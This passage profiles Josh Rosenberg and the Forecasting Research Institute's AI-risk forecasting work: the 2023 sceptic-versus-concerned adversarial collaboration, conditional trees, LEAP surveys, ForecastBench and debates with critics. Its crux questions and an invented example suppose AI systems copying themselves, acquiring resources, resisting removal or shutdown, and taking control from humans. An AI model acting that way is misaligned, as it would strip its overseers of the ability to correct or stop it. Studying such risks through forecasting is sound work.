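Rosenberg has continued to write research as chief executive. He is the first author of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), written with Karger, Tetlock and four others, and the second author of *Conditional Trees* (2024), after McCaslin. He has also explained and defended FRI's later AI projects in public. He is not an author on some of the institute's work. For example, FRI and the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote a follow-up post on the XPT and thanked him only for managing it.

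### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI after the XPT, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for concern. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The team chose 22 people for their opposing views. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and had stood out for careful reasoning and a willingness to collaborate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the "concerned" group, the team wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. The team found others by looking for AI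 safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject.

The participants worked together for eight weeks. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

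The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
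| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. The project had begun just after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The gap also remained when the team asked about a less extreme outcome, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 1% and 32%.

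### The cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions that took about an hour. Nearly all had a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened.

The best crux for bringing the two sides closer to agreement was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

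The team calculated the effect for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and the concerned participant 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found the abilities, the concerned participant's forecast would rise to 30.5% and the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If they did not, that forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The sceptic's forecast would hardly change in either case. The pair's forecasts together implied a 22% chance that testers would find the abilities, so the expected gap was about 21.6 points. On the study's logarithmic measure, the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

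Most of the expected agreement would come from testers not finding the abilities and the concerned group becoming slightly less worried. The median sceptic thought testers were very unlikely to find the abilities, but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if they did.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These people were superforecasters for the sceptics and, for the concerned group, five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If at least three of the five halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. On balance, learning the answer to this question would push the groups further apart.

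The median person in each group would not change their risk estimate in response to several widely discussed developments, such as US economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030 or the government requiring companies to test AI systems before release.

### Why the gap remained

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The first was that the two sides did not understand each other. At the end, each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side stated them, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and a person can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

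The second explanation was that participants expected different things to happen by 2030. They did, but none of the questions accounted for much of the gap. This is partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The team also did not ask what participants would think if several alarming things happened together, so it may have underestimated how much events by 2030 could change their minds.

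The third explanation, different expectations about the longer term, has more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought robotics would lag behind, some important tasks would still need people, and society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

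The groups came much closer to agreeing about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being. The sceptics' median implied a 30% chance that at least one would happen, compared with 40% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours highlighted this finding in September 2024. But the concerned group put most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics put most of it later, so the two sides would still give very different advice about what to do this decade.

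The last explanation was that the two groups disagreed about how to reason. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that everyone would die only if many separate things went wrong. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. They started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and argued that many things would have to go right for people to survive. This disagreement probably explains some of the different timelines too, so the third and fourth explanations overlap.

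Forecasts about the economy support the idea that the groups read evidence differently, but they also show divisions within each group. The team asked what a year of more than 15% global growth before 2070 would mean for the risk. Ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought this growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming.

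With only 11 people on each side, one person's forecast can set a median, and the team could not reliably rank most of the questions against each other. Some answers also changed with the time spent on them. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about an hour's work on a similar question, the median was 17%, which would imply that the deaths were a reason to worry less.

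The sample is large enough to show that long, well-organised debate can fail to bring informed people's views closer together. It does not show how common either view is among experts, because the team selected people who held one view or the other. For the same reason, the two medians do not represent the range of expert opinion.

One reader objected that the definition of catastrophe left out a future in which AI took control but people survived. Rosenberg replied that the team had wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but could not write satisfactory criteria for a lasting dystopia. He agreed that the question about AI displacing humans was a poor substitute, since people might willingly hand decisions to AI.

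### Conditional trees

The adversarial collaboration drew some of its candidate cruxes from the conditional trees that FRI had planned at its launch and that McCaslin and colleagues tested with experts. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on a forecasting site where anyone can answer the questions, their study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The final outcome in the trees was AI reducing the human population to below 5,000 before 2100.

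A forecaster first estimates the probability of the final outcome, then the probability of a nearer event, and then the probability of the final outcome if that event happens. Those three numbers determine the probability of the final outcome if the nearer event does not happen. The table below uses invented events and numbers, and its forecaster starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

| Invented event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it does not | Average change |
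|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company becomes the world's most valuable | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1 point |
| An AI system copies itself and resists removal | 10% | 40% | 6.7% | 6 points |
| An AI system kills a million people | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point |

The last column shows the average size of the change, weighted by probability. For the second event, a 10% chance of a 30-point rise and a 90% chance of a 3.3-point fall give an average of 6 points, which makes it the best question to watch. The first event is likely enough but would hardly change the forecast. The third would be far more alarming, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster expects to learn little by waiting for it.

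Building a tree means repeating the process along each branch to find which later event would be most informative if the earlier one had happened. *Roots of Disagreement* used a logarithmic version of the measure because Rosenberg and his colleagues thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% could matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

The method helps people see where they differ. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a reader can put their own probabilities into someone else's breakdown of a problem and compare the results. But the rankings depend on the forecasters' own beliefs. If forecasters misjudge how an event would affect the risk, they will pick the wrong events to watch, and nobody will be able to check those judgements for decades.

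### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's largest current study of AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys many more people about nearer events. The institute launched it on 10 November 2025 with 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 68 economists, and 152 computer scientists and people in the AI industry. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as tracking what these groups expect of AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, along with their reasons.

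The surveys come out in waves, roughly monthly at first. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the experts answered its questions on science and medicine in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the fourth wave, which covered AI's role in speeding up its own development and the value and hiring of technology companies.

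*LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, a secondhand account in Aigazine, reports that LEAP's experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms people at software engineering and finds major medical treatments by itself. They expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by then, up from about 4%.

Wave 8 followed on 2 June 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive and how long a task AI systems will be able to complete. For the first time, FRI repeated a question from the first wave, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The main advantage of a panel is that repeated questions show whether the same people change their minds as AI improves.

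In Wave 2, FRI also asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI has already progressed faster in mathematics than some of FRI's earlier forecasts predicted. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the XPT's superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

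The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also thought that fast progress in mathematics was unlikely. The median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. Neither group expected this to change the risk much. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would be 0.12%, and the concerned group's would be 20%, slightly lower than if it did not. By their own estimates, then, such progress would give the two groups little reason to agree.

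### Biological risk and ForecastBench

FRI published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* on 1 July 2025. For the study, experts and skilled forecasters estimated how much large language models might increase the danger from biological weapons or outbreaks, and how much safeguards would help. Rosenberg has described the results as useful to AI companies and governments deciding what protections to require. He credits Luca Righetti, a senior advisor to FRI who co-wrote the study, with separate research that provides the detailed arguments a survey leaves out.

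ForecastBench measures how well AI systems can forecast, using questions about future events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), GPT-4 scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101, where lower is better. In early 2026, Rosenberg said that AI could catch up with the best human forecasters in about a year if the trend continued. He expected AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, and wanted FRI to do much more of this work.

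Others are more cautious. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims that AI has matched superforecasters when they rest on tests using past events, since the answers can leak into the test. ForecastBench avoids that problem, but extending its trend line is still a forecast. In February 2026, FRI published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them on the benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for those views, and that FRI's blog post had left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its reading may still be right.

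### Rosenberg's stated views and his replies to critics

Rosenberg states his own views most fully in his early 2026 post, *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, where he also says that he co-founded FRI "with Phil Tetlock and others".

Rosenberg wrote that most forecasters had underestimated progress in AI capabilities, but that the evidence was less clear on their forecasts of how quickly people would adopt AI, how it would affect society and how dangerous it would be. He called the next few years "very unusual in human history" and said that reasonable people could disagree enormously about what the world would look like in 2030. He was surprised by how few experts in the AI industry and in policy expected the kind of transformation that AI companies' leaders and the AI safety community often describe. FRI planned to recruit more people who expected it, so that it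 could compare the two views fairly.

In these statements, Rosenberg takes fast progress seriously, but he doesn't say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. The medians in FRI's studies come from the participants' forecasts, not his own.

Some critics argue that such probabilities mean little. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, unlike the randomness of a dice roll. Suppose one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6, and giving a single number hides how much is unknown. CSET favours methods that report both ends of the range.

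Rosenberg and his co-authors had already conceded part of this in 2024, when they wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast technology well over such long periods, and that most research on forecasting accuracy covered two years or less. Karger has defended the numbers on more modest grounds, arguing that experts and forecasters may both be wrong, but that stating their beliefs gives others a clear place to start disagreeing. This is a good reason to collect the estimates, but a much weaker reason to base a decision on any one of them. Reporting a range like CSET's would often be more honest.

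*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a forecaster who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, called forecasting a solution in search of a problem. Rosenberg replied that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards and had advised senior US national security officials, but he could not share most of the details. He said elsewhere in the discussion that FRI gave its case studies to its funders and let them judge the impact, so others cannot check it.

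Another reader suggested that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that this work had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and domain experts had so far given fairly similar estimates. If so, the choice between the two groups matters less for those risks than for extinction. He admitted to "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future.
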